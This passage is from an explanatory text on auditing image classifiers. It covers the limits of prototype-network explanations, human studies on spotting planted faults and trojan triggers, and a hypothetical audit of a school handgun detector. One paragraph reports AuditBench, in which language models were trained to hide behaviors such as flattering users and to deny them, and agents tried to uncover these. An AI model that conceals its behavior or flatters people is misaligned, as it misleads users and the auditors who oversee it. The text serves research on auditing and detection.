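The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies the bird as royal. If it shows only its best match, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. But another photograph could have the same score of 8 for that beak and scores of 6 and 7 for the two emperor prototypes. Emperor would then win by 137 to 115, even though the same explanation would still apply.

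To find an explanation that guarantees the classifier's answer, a program adds prototypes from highest score to lowest and checks the worst case after each one. With only the royal's beak listed, every other score could be anywhere from 0 to 8, and emperor could win by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch fixes its score at 3 and limits the remaining scores to 3 or less. Royal then wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so these two scores are enough to guarantee the answer.

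Real networks need far more prototypes. For the 200 bird species, an explanation contained 239 on average, 217 when the network's answer was right and 352 when it was wrong. The average was below ten only for handwritten digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ordinary ProtoPNet explanations for the networks they tested are misleading. That conclusion seems too strong, because the worst case may combine scores that no photograph could produce. Their result shows that ten scores are not enough for this kind of proof, but it doesn't show that real pictures with the same ten scores get different labels.

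Another version of the method uses the triangle inequality. If a patch is 1 unit from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 units from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the second. For the small pictures in CIFAR-10, this reduced the average explanation from 41 scores to about 9. For birds, it made explanations longer, and when the network's answer was wrong, the explanation had to include all 98,000 patch-prototype pairs.

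Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to other prototype networks. With the score-by-score version, the results for birds were:

| Network | Accuracy | Average number of prototypes in an explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 1.0 seconds |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 | 0.3 seconds |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 0.2 seconds |
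| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.1 seconds |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 1.0 seconds |

A person could look through 18 prototypes, so the network's design matters a lot. The geometric version was much slower. One form averaged about 41 minutes per explanation for ProtoPNet and exceeded the time limit for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

Even a short explanation guarantees only that any picture with the listed scores gets the same label, not that the label is right. The network's wrong answers have such explanations too, so a program might prove that a picture of a student with a bag of chips must receive the label "gun". The guarantee may also cover very few other pictures, because they would need exactly the same listed scores.

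The proof also starts from the encoder's output. In *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues say their explanations assume the encoder is "a proper encoding of the input image". A proof about latent scores would have been just as valid for the network that relied on compression marks in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether people find planted faults

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting a fault in a network and checking whether people notice it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. In the defective versions of their dog breed classifiers, adding a planted signal, such as a text tag or a blurred background, made the model switch its prediction to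 a particular breed more than 85 percent of the time.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had received a warning about possible planted signals. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
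| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maps of influential pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The second row is closest to the auditor's method. People who saw training pictures gave sound and defective models the same median rating, with or without a warning. The pictures seem to have made them a little more cautious about every model. Only people who had both a warning and scores for named concepts tended to reject the defective models. Those scores work only if someone has thought of the right concept to test. The training pictures in this study came from an analysis done after training. Stored prototypes, which the study did not use, might have worked better.

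Johnson and colleagues studied faults that had arisen naturally. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 pictures on which an object detector often failed, and asked them to describe where it performed badly, for example "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then tested each description on other pictures that matched it, and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

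Of the 136 testable descriptions, 51 percent were correct. The share was 35 percent when students saw random errors and 73 percent when they saw errors grouped by the better of two programs, so a good choice of examples helped. However, a description's fit to the 20 pictures hardly predicted whether it was correct. For pictures chosen by the two programs, 60 percent of the descriptions that matched at least 15 pictures were correct, compared with 61 percent of all descriptions. All three students who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. A description that fits every example can therefore seem convincing and still be wrong about the detector.

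Trojans, which are triggers planted in a network to make it misclassify pictures, are a harder test. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which pasting a strawberry into a picture of a red wolf usually caused the picture to be classified as a goose. People tried to identify each trigger from eight options by looking at pictures that various programs had generated to reveal it. They were right 49 percent of the time with the best method from an earlier study, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing, and one competition entry did better. Triggers that changed a picture's whole style, such as a wood-grain texture, remained hard to find.

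One team in the competition generated pictures that strongly activated each label, and found that simply maximizing the activation tended to bring out a label's ordinary features and obscure subtler ones such as the planted trigger. The strongest examples of "goose" may therefore show geese even when a strawberry would also produce that label.

In more recent studies, AI agents do the inspecting. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a country, and not to admit to them. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which produced many varied texts for the model to continue, raised the figure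 to 58.0 percent. Showing the agent the most active features from a sparse autoencoder helped little with any type of model.

The most successful tools thus gave the agent more of the model's behavior to examine, though a stronger agent might make better use of the features. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that researchers plant these behaviors through narrow additional training, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to behaviors that arise naturally.

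*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with artificial pictures. The experiment compared two kinds of explanation with a simple method based only on the model's outputs. People had trouble interpreting concepts that a program had discovered, and edited pictures that changed the model's answer did not help significantly more than the simple method.

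*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) warns that high-quality examples can persuade people to accept wrong answers. It cites a study by Morrison and colleagues in which domain experts were more easily misled by correct examples that accompanied wrong recommendations, so the firearms instructor's expertise may not protect the auditor from this mistake.

### Auditing the label "handgun"

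An audit can combine inspection with tests on new cases. The results in this example are imaginary. The district has first ruled that working handguns and realistic replicas both count.

The auditor and the firearms instructor again examine the twelve stored images, but they also ask for each prototype's weight and the training pictures that match it best. All twelve images show handguns, and all the weights count in favor of the label. The auditor can now write that inspection found no visible fault in the stored examples.

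Next they compare the detector's similarity scores with human judgments. Reviewers who can't see the scores look at a stored image and two corridor pictures, and say which picture is more like the stored image. The detector's scores agree with the reviewers in 150 of 200 comparisons, or 75 percent, with a margin of about 6 points either way. Chance would give 50 percent. Most of the disagreements involve power tools, so the auditor can report partial agreement about resemblance and a likely weakness with power tools, but not an error rate. The test should include some rotated or cropped pictures, because *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) describes a study in which such changes led ProtoPNet to match prototypes from different classes.

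The auditor then changes one property at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that each edit should ideally alter a single concept and keep the picture realistic, since networks behave unpredictably on unnatural pictures. The instructor therefore photographs the same pistol in the same corridor again after each change. Changing the pistol's color hardly affects its score of 4.0, but laying it on a bench with no hand in view lowers the score to 1.5. The auditor can write that, in these pictures, the detector relied partly on a hand.

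Such mixed reasons seem common. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that many decisions by vision models rest on both relevant and irrelevant concepts, such as water in pictures of ships. The auditor also has to remove every copy of a property. Nauta and Seifert note that a prototype for a car tire will still respond if someone covers only one of the four tires.

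A program could suggest further properties to test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that lists hypotheses about what biases a classifier, such as lighting, camera angle or setting. The agent then runs experiments and revises the list.

For the near misses, volunteers hold 40 objects, including drills, phones, staplers and bags of chips, the way people hold pistols. The detector flags six of them. The auditor can report that the detector mistakes these six for handguns, but not that it has a false alarm rate of 15 percent, because the auditor chose the objects for their difficulty. After the developer retrains the detector, the auditor repeats the earlier steps on the new version with 40 new objects, since the developer could have trained it on the old ones. This time the detector flags none.

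The auditor draws the random samples only at this point. The first contains 30,000 frames without guns, from random cameras and times over a school year. A sample this large is practical because people have to check only the frames that raise an alert. The detector raises no alerts, which supports a false alarm rate of at most 0.01 percent.

For the second sample, the auditor stages 300 scenes after school hours and chooses the camera, lighting, weapon and way of carrying it by lottery. The detector misses two of the 300 handguns, so the upper bound is about 2.1 percent. It has failed to support the claim of 1 in 100 that the district wanted. The auditor can still sign a weaker certificate:

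> In staged scenes of the kinds listed, the software with this checksum misses at most 2.1 percent of visible handguns, as the district defines them. It raises a false alarm on at most one in 10,000 gun-free frames from the district's indoor cameras. Each bound has 95 percent confidence. Neither bound applies to any single type of weapon, or after the software, the cameras or the definition changes.
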